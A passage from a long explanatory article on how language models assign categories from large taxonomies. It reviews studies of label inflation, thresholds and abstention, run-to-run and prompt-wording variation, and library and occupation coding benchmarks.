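| 4 | 1.54 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 1.92 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 3.0 | 12.6 |
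| 6 | 2.31 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.4 | 17.0 |

F1 is highest with four labels, although the third and fourth are each more likely wrong than right. The program has the exact probability of every label and still assigns 54% more labels than the experts. An inflation ratio of about 1.5 is therefore not, on its own, evidence of bad judgment.

If the user can put a price on each error, the rule is simpler. Leaving out a category costs *p* times the cost of a miss, on average, and including it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The program should include the category if

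p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

An airline that wants to keep its ads away from articles about plane crashes may consider a miss five times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is then 1/6, so it should accept five labels in the example. A hospital that risks billing for a disease the patient doesn't have may instead consider a false alarm five times as bad as a miss. That raises the threshold to 5/6, so the hospital should accept only one label.

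Lipton and colleagues stress that the cost threshold depends only on the costs, while the F1 threshold depends on how good the system is. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the F1 threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it falls as the system gets worse. A system that can't distinguish between texts at all maximises expected F1 for a category by assigning that category to every text.

When researchers average F1 over categories, each category has its own threshold, which can produce odd results. To maximise this average, a system should assign a rare category whose best achievable F1 is 0.1 to every text with at least a 5% chance of belonging there. Lipton and colleagues studied biomedical articles that could take any of 26,853 subject terms. They found that if a system had lost the information it needed to recognise rare terms, maximising the per-label average would make it assign those terms frequently,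 which they considered far from desirable.

Kamen's prompt didn't mention F1 or the cost of errors, so there is no reason to think that the models were following either rule.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

An operator could write the rule into the instructions, for example by asking only for categories with at least a 35% chance of being right. Tests on a simpler task suggest that small models wouldn't follow it. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a stated threshold.

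With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should never lower abstention. Abstention depended on the wording and hardly at all on the threshold. When the models had to answer, they got 35% to 61% of the questions right, so by abstaining on 91% they missed many questions they could have answered correctly.

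The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To test this, Moon supplied the probability in the prompt and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time at thresholds of 75% and 90%.

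Ordinary software can apply a threshold reliably, but it needs a probability for each category, and a written list doesn't provide one.

### One yes/no question per category

One way to get these probabilities is to ask about each category separately and compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". The categories' probabilities then don't have to add up to 100%, so several can be high or all can be low.

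Ma and colleagues tried this by asking whether each label was "reasonable" for the text, with mixed results. For the instruction-trained 70B model, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.43 on one emotion dataset but fell from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral values. For the 8B model, it fell on both. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compares separate questions with a single structured answer and also finds small differences. With PLLuM-8B, separate questions raised F1 from 0.821 to 0.848 for the label "neutral" and lowered it from 0.911 to 0.903 for "negative".

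Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, classified texts with models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. In one version, a single prompt listed all the categories with a blank answer for each. The model answered "yes" for the first category on 99.4% of the texts in an emotion dataset, although that category applied to only about 5% of them. When Kumar changed the order, whichever category came first got the excess "yes" answers. Asking about each category separately removed this source of excess labels.

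The results also depended on how the question was phrased. On a set of Reuters news articles with 20 categories, Kumar first asked whether the document "expressed" each topic, and pooled F1 was 60.6. Asking about the document's "main topic" raised it to 80.5, or 78.1 on average over three runs. The articles had only 1.2 expert labels each on average, so the second question was probably closer to what the experts had done. An article can express many topics besides its main one, so asking about the main topic is an easy way to discourage loosely related labels.

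Kumar used 200 labelled texts to choose the thresholds, so the method isn't fully zero-shot. One option was to pick the threshold at which the model assigned as many labels on average as the experts did. This brings the inflation ratio on those texts to about 1 by design, but it may not give the best F1. In the publisher's example, matching the experts would mean assigning two or three labels per article, whereas F1 is highest with four.

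Asking about each category separately also takes a lot of computation. The general-purpose part of the IAB taxonomy would need 690 questions per text, and ICD-10-CM would need more than 70,000. Software can reduce this by processing the text once and reusing the result for every question. The alternative is to ask only about a shortlist, which can leave out correct categories. For a set of European laws with 100 possible topics, Kumar's shortlists of 32 contained 31.2% of the expert labels, so recall couldn't exceed that figure.

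*KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser scale for medical codes. A program retrieves candidate codes, and a language model uses the patient's notes to rate each one as supported, possible or not supported. The system keeps both supported and possible codes, which amounts to a low threshold. A hospital more worried about wrong codes than missed ones could keep only the supported codes.

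### Predicting the number of labels first

Liu and colleagues let the language model choose each book's Library of Congress headings but gave it a target number in the prompt. They predicted that number from the book's title and abstract, using a linear regression trained on library records. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 2,100 books. In the last two rows, a program replaced each invented heading with the real one closest in meaning.

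| Method | Terms per book | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14.89 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.135 |
| Predicted number | 3.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.244 |
| Twice the predicted number | 5.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.223 |
| Three times the predicted number | 8.26 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.186 |
| No limit, inventions replaced | 14.69 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.155 |
| Predicted number, inventions replaced | 3.23 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.300 |

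Precision and recall imply that cataloguers had assigned roughly two and a half headings per book, so the limit cut the inflation ratio from about 6 to about 1.3. F1 rose by 80%, but recall fell by a third, which is more than the "small sacrifice" Liu and colleagues describe.

These results fit the F1 rule. With the limit set to the predicted number of terms, F1 was 0.244, so further terms needed at least a 12% chance of being right to raise it. Doubling the limit added about 2.4 terms per book, but only about 10% of them were right, and F1 fell. Raising the limit to three times the predicted number lowered F1 again, as about 4% of the newly added terms were right.

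The prediction itself may have contributed little. It was off by 1.09 headings on average, and its correlation with the true number was 0.37. With a correlation that low, guessing the same average number for every book would have increased the typical error (root mean square) by at most 8%. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues tested fixed targets against predicted ones, using a prompt that asked for headings in three rounds. F1 was 0.149 with fixed targets of 2, 3 and 5 headings and 0.164 with targets based on the prediction, for almost the same total number of terms. A library without training records might therefore get much of the benefit by asking for about three headings.

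The choice of model also made a large difference. Without a limit, GPT-3.5 returned 5.56 terms per book and had an F1 of 0.318, higher than Llama's best result. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 both returned about 13.4 terms, but R1 found 69% of the cataloguers' headings and V3 found 32%. Longer lists tend to raise a given model's recall, but a model that chooses terms poorly can still miss most of the headings.

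Llama often kept listing terms until it was cut off, even after ten passes through 76,160 library records with an efficient training method. It returned 33.76 terms per book when the software cut off answers at 150 tokens, 24.73 at 100 tokens and 14.11 at 50, so the cutoff was evidently ending many of the lists. The training setup may not have taught the model to write the token that marks the end of an answer.

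The scores may be somewhat too low throughout. For *Museum Rhetoric*, Liu and colleagues report a recall of 0.2, but two of the five headings match, which gives 0.4. For the three-round prompt on the same book, they report 0.4, but three headings match, which gives 0.6. Their software may have missed similar matches elsewhere.

### When no category fits

Asking for a target number of categories does more harm when a text fits none of them, because the model has to be able to return nothing. An early test found that models rarely did. In *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave models questions from bank customers and a list of 77 possible intents, such as an unrecognised card payment. GPT-4o chose the correct intent 69.4% of the time. When the researchers removed the correct intent from the list and told the model to answer "none-of-them" if nothing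 fitted, it did so for 6.2% of the questions. When they instead included "none-of-them" in the list, the model chose it for 1.8%.

The same model did much better on simple reading questions with only a few options. When the prompt mentioned that every option might be wrong, the model rejected all the wrong answers about 80% of the time. Four people who answered a sample of these questions did so at least 96% of the time. There was no human comparison for the 77 intents, and some of them are close enough in meaning that a person might also have settled for a near match.

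More recent models still choose wrong options. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid and warned that a wrong choice would lose a point. GPT-5 chose a wrong option 11.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 20.7%. Across nine models, the rate ranged from 9.9% to 52.2%.

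Lack of knowledge explains few of these errors. On the questions each model had consistently answered correctly before the change, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4%. The problem may also be worse outside mathematics. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 14.4% of the mathematics questions and 46.5% of a smaller set covering many subjects, though the two sets differ in other ways.

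As in Moon's tests, the wording mattered more than the numbers. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference. When the prompt stated only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose wrongly on 31.2% of the questions it could otherwise answer. Adding that there might be no valid option cut this to 9.1%. A classification prompt should therefore say that some texts fit no category. This won't always be enough, since the models that de Almeida and colleagues tested on primary-care codes could return an empty answer but rarely did.

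Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it abstain when it shouldn't. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested this by adding an "Unknown" option to questions that had a correct answer. On one set of true-or-false logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 78.4% of the time without the option, but chose "Unknown" for 42.4% of the problems with it. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word also triggered the effect, so the model wasn't simply expressing doubt. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, which are more like choosing from a taxonomy, it chose "Unknown" at most 3.6% of the time.

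### Too few labels

Models don't always assign too many categories. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, found that models including GPT and Grok put far too many posts in "Other" when human annotators had filed them under headings such as Technology, International and Education. Counting the labels per post wouldn't reveal this error, because one valid category replaces another. The models also missed many posts containing sarcasm or hate speech, and some missed more than 75% of them.

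Training can also make a model's lists slightly too short. When Liu and colleagues updated all of Llama's parameters in a single pass through the library records, the model returned 1.94 terms per book, a little below the cataloguers' average, and found only 13% of their headings. After three passes, it returned 21.56 terms per book and found 29%. A limit of three headings would have shortened the lists after three passes but done little after one pass, when the main problem was the choice of headings. Only 14% of the terms in those short lists matched the cataloguers'.

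## Missed categories and answers that change

A model can miss a category no matter how many labels it assigns, and its recall can be inconsistent in four ways. Experts filed the surfing article under Surfing and Beach Travel, but one model might find both categories while another finds only Surfing. The same model might find Beach Travel on one run and miss it on the next. It might also stop finding Beach Travel when someone rewords the prompt or reorders the categories. Finally, it might reliably find broad, common categories but often miss narrow or rare ones.

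### What an average hides

Suppose a model finds 80% of 1,000 expert labels. It might find the same 800 on every run and always miss the other 200, perhaps because they belong to rare categories. Or it might have an 80% chance of finding each label on each run, and so miss a different set of about 200 each time. Two runs would agree on all 1,000 labels in the first case and on about 680 in the second (640 that both runs found and 40 that both missed). Average recall is 80% in both cases, but running the model again would recover many of the missing labels in the second case and none in the first.

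A model can also raise its average recall by assigning more labels, without choosing them any better. A program that assigned all 690 IAB categories to every text would have perfect recall. The range of 0.60 to 0.87 across Kamen's ten models therefore partly reflects how many labels each one gave. Tasks with exactly one correct category avoid this problem, because every miss is also a wrong label and recall over all texts equals the share of texts that the model classified correctly. Most of the experiments below use such tasks.

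### Different models, different misses

Achananuparp and Lim asked five inexpensive models to assign occupation codes to 11,920 American job records, each with a job title and a company name. In one version, the models wrote the code from memory. In another, a program used a model's first answer and explanation to search the taxonomy, and the model ranked the ten closest occupations. The table compares these results with the earlier memory test, in which the models had to write the code for an official title.

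| Model | Official titles: correct major group | Official titles: correct full code | Job records coded from memory | Job records coded with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 67% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 67% | 38% | 28% | 76% |
| Mistral Small | 74% | 22% | 4% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73% | 10% | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25% | 8% | 6% | 76% |

When the five models coded jobs from memory, the best coded 12 times as many correctly as the worst. With search, all five were within about five percentage points of each other. Most of the gap without search therefore came from how well they remembered the codes rather than how well they understood the job titles.

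The prompts contained one worked example, so this was not strictly a zero-shot test. GPT-4o, rather than an expert, chose the reference codes from those the tested methods had proposed. Achananuparp and Lim report an 82% correlation between its choices and a human annotator's on 100 records. The scores are more useful for comparing the models than for judging how many jobs they coded correctly.

Different models can also misclassify different texts. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, the best of three models had a weighted F1 of 0.713, but always picking whichever model was right would have given 0.949. That figure overstates how complementary the models are, because there were only three possible answers, and three models guessing at random would include the correct one 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). The study's trained combiner provides better evidence. It reached 0.727 using only the models'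 probabilities and gained another 8.1 points when it also used the content of the text, so which model to trust evidently depended on what the text was about.

Simple agreement between models can mislead too. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked models to compare pairs of business models. Google's models agreed 75% of the time, but one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, always chose option A. Researchers allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

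κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If one model always answers A and another answers A for 75% of the texts, they will agree on 75% of the texts regardless of their content. Kappa is zero in that case. It was also zero for Google's models, compared with 0.085 for Anthropic's and 0.608 for OpenAI's.

More recent models disagree mainly about texts that people also disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same instructions for 14 classification tasks from political science, with 100 texts in each. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among the students and between the students and the models. But these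 were yes-or-no tasks, so the models didn't have to search a long list of categories or remember any codes.

### The same prompt, run again

Software usually picks each token of a model's answer partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Even then, identical prompts often produce different answers. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. Providers process many requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the calculations. With software that removes this effect, all 1,000 responses were the same.

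Such small changes matter only when the model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they had a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. A short answer also has fewer tokens that could change, so a list of labels should vary less than an essay, except where two categories fit the text almost equally well.

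In an older test on medical reports, the models' answers changed between runs. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 analyse each report ten times for a set of conditions. GPT-4 gave the same answers for every condition in all ten runs for 73.6% of the reports, and GPT-3.5 did so for 59.2%. One report described an "active smoker" who had quit a month earlier. GPT-3.5 recorded this patient as a smoker in six of the ten runs, and GPT-4 recorded the patient's chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as present in five runs and absent in five.

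Requiring every label in a report to stay the same is a strict standard. If a report has ten labels and each has a 97% chance of staying the same, the chance that none changes is only 74%. Agreement is higher when labels are counted individually. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a model assigned 408 labels in each of three runs. Average performance was similar across the runs, and any two runs agreed on 95.1% to 96.6% of the labels, so 14 to 20 labels changed between them.

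Some measures of consistency barely reflect changes in answers between runs. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored medical students' summaries five times. The intraclass correlation, which compares variation between runs with variation between summaries, was at least 0.88 for every model. Fleiss' kappa, which is like Cohen's but handles more than two runs, ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. Fleiss' kappa is the more relevant measure for an operator who needs the same label every time.

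Consistent answers can also be wrong. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three models classify Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey, twice each at temperature zero. Mistral NeMo gave identical answers both times, and the other two came close. But GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, still did worse than other methods unless it had been trained on the task. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) kept the temperature above zero because a label that stays the same despite some randomness is more likely to have clear support in the text.

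Many researchers run a model several times and take a majority vote, which can make categories that the model usually misses even harder to find. Suppose the runs are independent. If a correct category has a 60% chance of appearing in each run, a majority of five runs will include it 68% of the time. If its chance is 40%, voting lowers that to 32%. Keeping every label that appears in any of the five runs would find the 40% category 92% of the time, but it would also add excess categories, including 41% of the wrong labels that have a 10% chance per run.

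### Changing the words

Rewording a prompt can change far more answers than running the same prompt again. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had two small models sort 500 questions into only six categories by the type of answer expected, such as a person, a place or a number. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%.

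GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt told it to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer. It did worst, by 26 points, when the prompt asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Few people would predict that gap. Tone explained little of the variation, since formal prompts averaged 73.7% and conversational ones 69.9%.

Liu also took majority votes over sets of ten prompts. Accuracy rose by about 9%, and the variation between sets was 90% lower than between single prompts. Some of that drop in variation was inevitable, because two sets of ten drawn from the same 20 prompts share five prompts on average.

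How the text is written can have the same effect. Kononykhina and Schierholz (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Advance Occupational Coding?*, used an embedding model to match Germans' descriptions of their jobs to official occupations, and found that capitalization could change the suggestions. German job titles also usually have a male and a female form, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" (author). Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, in *Mind the Gap*, found that switching between the two changed the top five suggested codes for 54% to 82% of titles, depending on the model. A changed list may still include the correct code, so these figures overstate how many jobs would get a different final code.

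In 119 experiments on German survey data, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2026, *Between the Embedding and the Prompt*) found that changing how the operator described the categories also shifted classification accuracy, by 11 to 21 percentage points. The respondents' wording had a larger effect than any choice of model or design. Asking respondents for more detail about their work might therefore improve accuracy more than switching to a better model.

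### Long lists and early options

A large taxonomy also gives the model more wrong categories to choose from. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Overwhelmed by Choice* by adding wrong options to questions with one correct answer. On a medical diagnosis task, GPT-5.4 was right 98.5% of the time with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. An open model, Qwen3-30B, fell to about 9% with 640.

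Some decline in accuracy is expected, since a longer list is likely to contain more near-synonyms of the right answer. Prompt length explains little of the decline. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the diagnosis task by at most 8.5 points, and slightly raised it on a task about finding relevant passages. Increasing the number of options from 5 to 160 on the passage task lowered the same model's accuracy from 95.3% to 62.2%.

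The order of the list also affects which categories a model misses. Lin and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the list, but with 160 diagnoses to choose from, three open models took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list. In an alphabetical taxonomy, a model with this bias would tend to miss Travel more often than Automotive. Running the same prompt again wouldn't reveal the problem, because Travel would be near the end every time.

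One remedy is to split the list into small groups, have the model pick the best option from each, and repeat with the options it picked. Another is to shuffle the list several times and combine the answers. Each raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options, but both require extra calls to the model.

Using a search program to shorten the list of categories can help or hurt, since a shorter list helps only if the right category is still on it. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Qwen3-32B classified products from the Indian online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. Showing it only the 20 closest categories raised its per-label F1 at the lowest tier from 65.5 to 72.3. On scientific abstracts with 134 categories, the same step lowered F1 from 56.6 to 52.4.

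### Results for the three prompt layouts

Yoshimura and Kashima compared their three layouts on 1,800 scientific abstracts and 1,800 Amazon reviews, using one commercial model, GPT-4o mini. The table gives zero-shot accuracy at each tier.

| Layout | Abstracts, tier 1 | Abstracts, tier 2 | Reviews, tier 1 | Reviews, tier 2 | Reviews, tier 3 | Prompt tokens per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
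| List of leaves | 67.7% | 39.3% | 63.7% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 1,337 |
| Full paths | 62.7% | 40.1% | 81.7% | 59.1% | 49.1% | 3,354 |
| One tier at a time | 61.6% | 40.5% | 84.7% | 57.6% | 43.6% | 511 |

For the abstracts, the layout made almost no difference at the lowest tier. The scores are within 1.2 points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,800 texts and one published result per layout. For the reviews, the model found almost twice as many correct leaves with full paths as with the plain list. With the plain list, it chose a leaf from the wrong tier 1 category for more than a third of the reviews, perhaps because many product names are ambiguous without their parent categories. Working down one tier at a time was 5.5 points less accurate than using full paths, but used less than a sixth of the tokens.

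At the lowest tier, a conventional classifier trained on 1,250 labelled texts got 57.1% of the abstracts right, more than any of the prompts, and 37.7% of the reviews. Yoshimura and Kashima write that it generally beat the prompts on the reviews too, but in their results full paths and the tier-by-tier method did better than the classifier at both lower tiers.

### How errors build up from tier to tier

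A model that works down a taxonomy has to be right at every tier. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of four tiers, provided that it was right at the tier above, it will reach the correct leaf only 66% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

To get 90% of the leaves right, a tier-by-tier method would have to be 97.4% accurate at each of four tiers. Errors also compound across the three tiers of the Amazon reviews. The method chose the right tier 1 category for 84.7% of the reviews, the right tier 2 category for 68.0% of those, and the right leaf for 75.4% of the reviews with both earlier tiers right. Multiplying these rates gives 43.4%, close to the published 43.6%.

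The accuracy of the other layouts can be broken down in the same way, but only the tier-by-tier search makes the model choose a branch permanently before it sees the narrower categories.

This method did worse than full paths on the reviews, but bad early choices don't explain why. It was more accurate at tier 1 (84.7% against 81.7%) and lost its lead at the lower tiers. When the tier 1 category was right, it chose the right tier 2 category 68.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for full paths.

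An operator can reduce the damage by following several branches at once, although this may add excess labels when a text can have more than one label. An operator can also check each choice before moving down, as *HCRE* (2026) does when classifying relationships between people, places and organisations mentioned in different documents. The check improved accuracy at every tier and reduced the share of errors that came from a mistake at a higher tier.

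### Occupation codes from broad to narrow

*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these occupation-coding tests. It used 36,062 job descriptions, translated from Chinese, from a study of lymphoma in East Asia. For each one, a program searched the official index of ISCO-88, an older edition of the international classification, for the 30 closest occupations. A small model, Qwen3-14B, cut these to five and then chose one. The system repeated the last two steps five times and took a majority vote. It needed no jobs labelled by experts.

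| Tier | Categories | Accuracy | Mean F1 per label | Share still correct, of jobs correct one tier up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70.7% | 0.70 | n/a |
| 2 | 28 | 64.7% | 0.50 | 92% |
| 3 | 116 | 55.8% | 0.46 | 86% |
| 4 | 390 | 42.6% | 0.39 | 76% |

Each tier was harder than the one above it. Three existing tools got 17.7% to 26.0% right at tier 4, while human coders at different centres agreed on 51% to 56% of the jobs.

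Most of the misses happened after the search. The correct code was missing from the 30 search results for 12.2% of the jobs. For another 18.4%, the model left it off the shortlist, and for 26.8%, it shortlisted the correct code but did not choose it. The final choice improved accuracy very little, because taking the first code on the shortlist would have been right 41.4% of the time.

Among the most common occupations in each major group, accuracy ranged from 95.1% for primary school teachers to 1.5% for a catch-all category of administrative staff. Accuracy for bookkeepers was 2.3%, and the system coded more than half of them as accounting clerks, who do similar work at a lower skill level. Job descriptions often don't mention skill level, so reading them more carefully wouldn't always help.

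The most common code here was among those missed most often, whereas trained medical classifiers are known to be weak on rare codes. "Market gardeners and crop growers" made up 7.1% of the jobs, and the system found only 3.9% of them. In almost half of these cases it chose "field crop and vegetable growers", a narrower category within the same group. The experts' code, 6110, ends in a zero, which in this dataset marks a description too vague for tier 4, so the system chose the right branch but went one tier too far. It made the opposite mistake with mechanics who repair farm and industrial machinery, stopping at the broader group for 41.7% of them. A model can therefore miss a category by choosing the wrong level of detail, even when it identifies the kind of job correctly.

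### Rules for categories that a model confuses

*From Confusion to Clarity* tries to separate pairs of categories that models confuse, like bookkeepers and accounting clerks. Its method first runs a model on labelled texts and counts how often the model mistakes each category for another. It then selects the smallest set of pairs that accounts for at least 75% of the errors. For each mistake in those pairs, a language model explains what in the text pointed to the correct category. It then condenses the explanations for each pair into one rule.

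For each new text, a program finds the ten closest categories and, for each one, adds the category the model most often confuses with it. The prompt includes the rules for any pairs on the list. The table shows the effect at the lowest tier of the Flipkart taxonomy.

| Method | Correct category not on the list | Correct category on the list but not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ten closest categories | 14% | 15.5% |
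| With often-confused categories added | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| With rules added as well | 1.9% | 17.1% |

After the often-confused categories were added, the list nearly always included the right answer, but that answer was harder to pick out. Rules comparing two specific categories then recovered most of that loss. If both columns are shares of all products, total errors fell from 29.5% to 19.0%. General descriptions of each category, written from the same rules, helped less, with a per-label F1 of 74.8 compared with 76.7 for the paired rules.

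The gains were much smaller elsewhere. Compared with listing every category, the full method raised F1 from 56.6 to 57.7 on scientific abstracts and from 57.1 to 58.9 on legal clauses. The rules can also be wrong. When the study's three authors each reviewed 50 of the Flipkart rules, they accepted 87.3% on average.

The method learns the rules from about 12,300 labelled products, so it isn't zero-shot. An operator with that many examples could instead train a conventional classifier. The better of the two that the study tested reached an F1 of 81.7. With a tenth of the examples, about three per category, that classifier fell to 31.8, while the rule method still reached 70.2.

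## When the expert labels are incomplete

Suppose six categories apply to an article, but the experts list only four of them. A model that returns all six and no others has an inflation ratio of 6/4, or 1.5, and a precision of 4/6, or 0.67. A model that returns only the experts' four scores 1.0 on both measures, even though it misses two categories that apply.

If every expert label is right, measured precision has two parts:

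measured precision = true precision × share of the model's correct labels that the experts also listed

In Kamen's advertising test, GPT OSS-120B had a measured precision of 0.47. If the experts had listed only two-thirds of the correct labels it gave, its true precision would be 0.70. Omissions could explain all of its unmatched labels only if the experts had missed more than half of the correct categories it found. If six categories applied to the average text, GPT OSS-120B's 5.36 labels per text would be slightly too few, while LLaMA 3.3 70B's 10.51 would still be 75% too many. Kamen reports no second check of the expert labels, so the study can't show how much of the measured inflation was model error.

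### Ten methods at the German National Library

One way to find out is to ask librarians about the labels that don't match the official record. Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) did this at the German National Library in *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, when they compared ten methods of assigning subject terms to German academic books. (XMLC, or extreme multi-label classification, means choosing several labels from a very large set.) Their vocabulary was a part of the GND with 204,056 terms, including 94,362 subject headings and about 45,000 names of people. The 4,651 test books were spread evenly over 20 subject areas. The methods saw only a book's title in one version of the test and its first 30,000 characters in the other.

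Six of the methods were classifiers trained on the library's past records. Two others matched the words or meaning of the text to terms in the vocabulary. The last two used generative language models to produce keywords, then mapped those keywords to GND terms. LLM-Ensemble, the library's entry in the GND competition, has a few fixed examples in its prompts. KI-FSPrompt searches the training records for similar books to use as examples, so it needs a large collection of labelled books. Because both use examples, neither is strictly zero-shot.

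Librarians also rated the top five suggestions from six of the methods as false, slightly useful, useful or very useful. They judged whether a term would be a good search query for finding the book, even if the cataloguing rules would not allow it. Kähler and colleagues then gave partial credit for useful terms that weren't in the official record:

graded precision = (matching suggestions + sum of the ratings of the others, each from 0 to 1) / all suggestions

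If two of five suggestions match the record and the other three are rated 2/3, 1/3 and 0, graded precision is 3/5, or 0.6, compared with an ordinary precision of 0.4. Graded recall is calculated with similar partial credit, and graded F1 combines the two.

In the table, "rare terms weighted" means that rare terms affect the score more than common ones. A dash means Kähler and colleagues report no score.

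| Method | F1, titles | F1, text | F1 with rare terms weighted, titles | F1 with rare terms weighted, text | Librarians' graded F1, titles | Librarians' graded F1, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XR-Transformer (trained) | 0.467 | 0.398 | 0.421 | 0.339 | 0.530 | 0.512 |
| KI-FSPrompt (generative) | 0.453 | – | 0.436 | – | – | – |
| DiSMEC++ (trained) | 0.426 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.305 | – | – |
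| Omikuji (trained) | 0.417 | 0.343 | 0.370 | 0.277 | 0.499 | 0.525 |
| NGAME (trained) | 0.391 | – | 0.383 | – | – | – |
| LLM-Ensemble (generative) | 0.382 | 0.364 | 0.379 | 0.362 | 0.576 | 0.601 |
| ZestXML (trained) | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.359 | 0.301 | 0.459 | 0.451 |
| AttentionXML (trained) | 0.367 | 0.188 | 0.298 | 0.124 | 0.523 | 0.337 |
| Matching by meaning | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.274 | 0.295 | 0.433 | 0.488 |
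| Matching by words | 0.274 | 0.303 | 0.266 | 0.277 | – | – |

Measured against the official records, XR-Transformer, a trained classifier, came first in both versions. When rare terms were weighted more heavily, a generative method came first in both, but its lead on titles depends on choosing the best list length for each method. On a measure that covers all list lengths, XR-Transformer stayed ahead of KI-FSPrompt (0.389 against 0.339), partly because KI-FSPrompt returns only three to ten terms per book.

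LLM-Ensemble had a clearer advantage in the librarians' ratings. On titles, it was 8.5 points behind XR-Transformer by ordinary F1 but 4.6 points ahead by graded F1. It made only slightly more "very useful" suggestions than the other methods. Its advantage came mostly from suggesting terms that librarians considered useful or slightly useful, where the other methods more often suggested false ones.

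The comparison has some weaknesses. Librarians rated each method on a different set of 524 to 586 books, and they didn't rate KI-FSPrompt. They also saw a method's suggestions for a book before they assigned its official terms, so the suggestions may have influenced the official record. The test books have 4.04 official terms on average, compared with 2.76 and 3.37 in the two sets of training records. This may be because librarians added terms they would otherwise have left out, but the test set also has a different mix of subjects.

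Some official terms can't be inferred from a book's title, because the librarians who assigned them had the whole book. Medical coding has the same problem. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025), reviewers checked 100 German tumour descriptions and found that the recorded ICD-10 code followed fully from the text in only 70. A description of a kidney tumour, for example, might omit whether it was malignant, which the code depends on. A model that misses such a code or guesses wrong hasn't necessarily misread the text.

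### What librarians thought of the unmatched terms

The earlier GND competition gives a rough breakdown of the unmatched labels. D'Souza and colleagues had librarians review the entries for 122 records and mark each term as correct, technically correct but irrelevant, or incorrect. The table compares the library's language-model system, DNB-AI, with Annif, which relied mainly on trained classifiers. The second row is the difference between precision based on the librarians' judgments and precision measured against the catalogue.

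| Top five suggestions | DNB-AI | Annif |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the catalogue | 25% | 26% |
| Not in the catalogue, but correct according to librarians | 28% | 20% |
| Technically correct but irrelevant | 21% | 20% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 34% |

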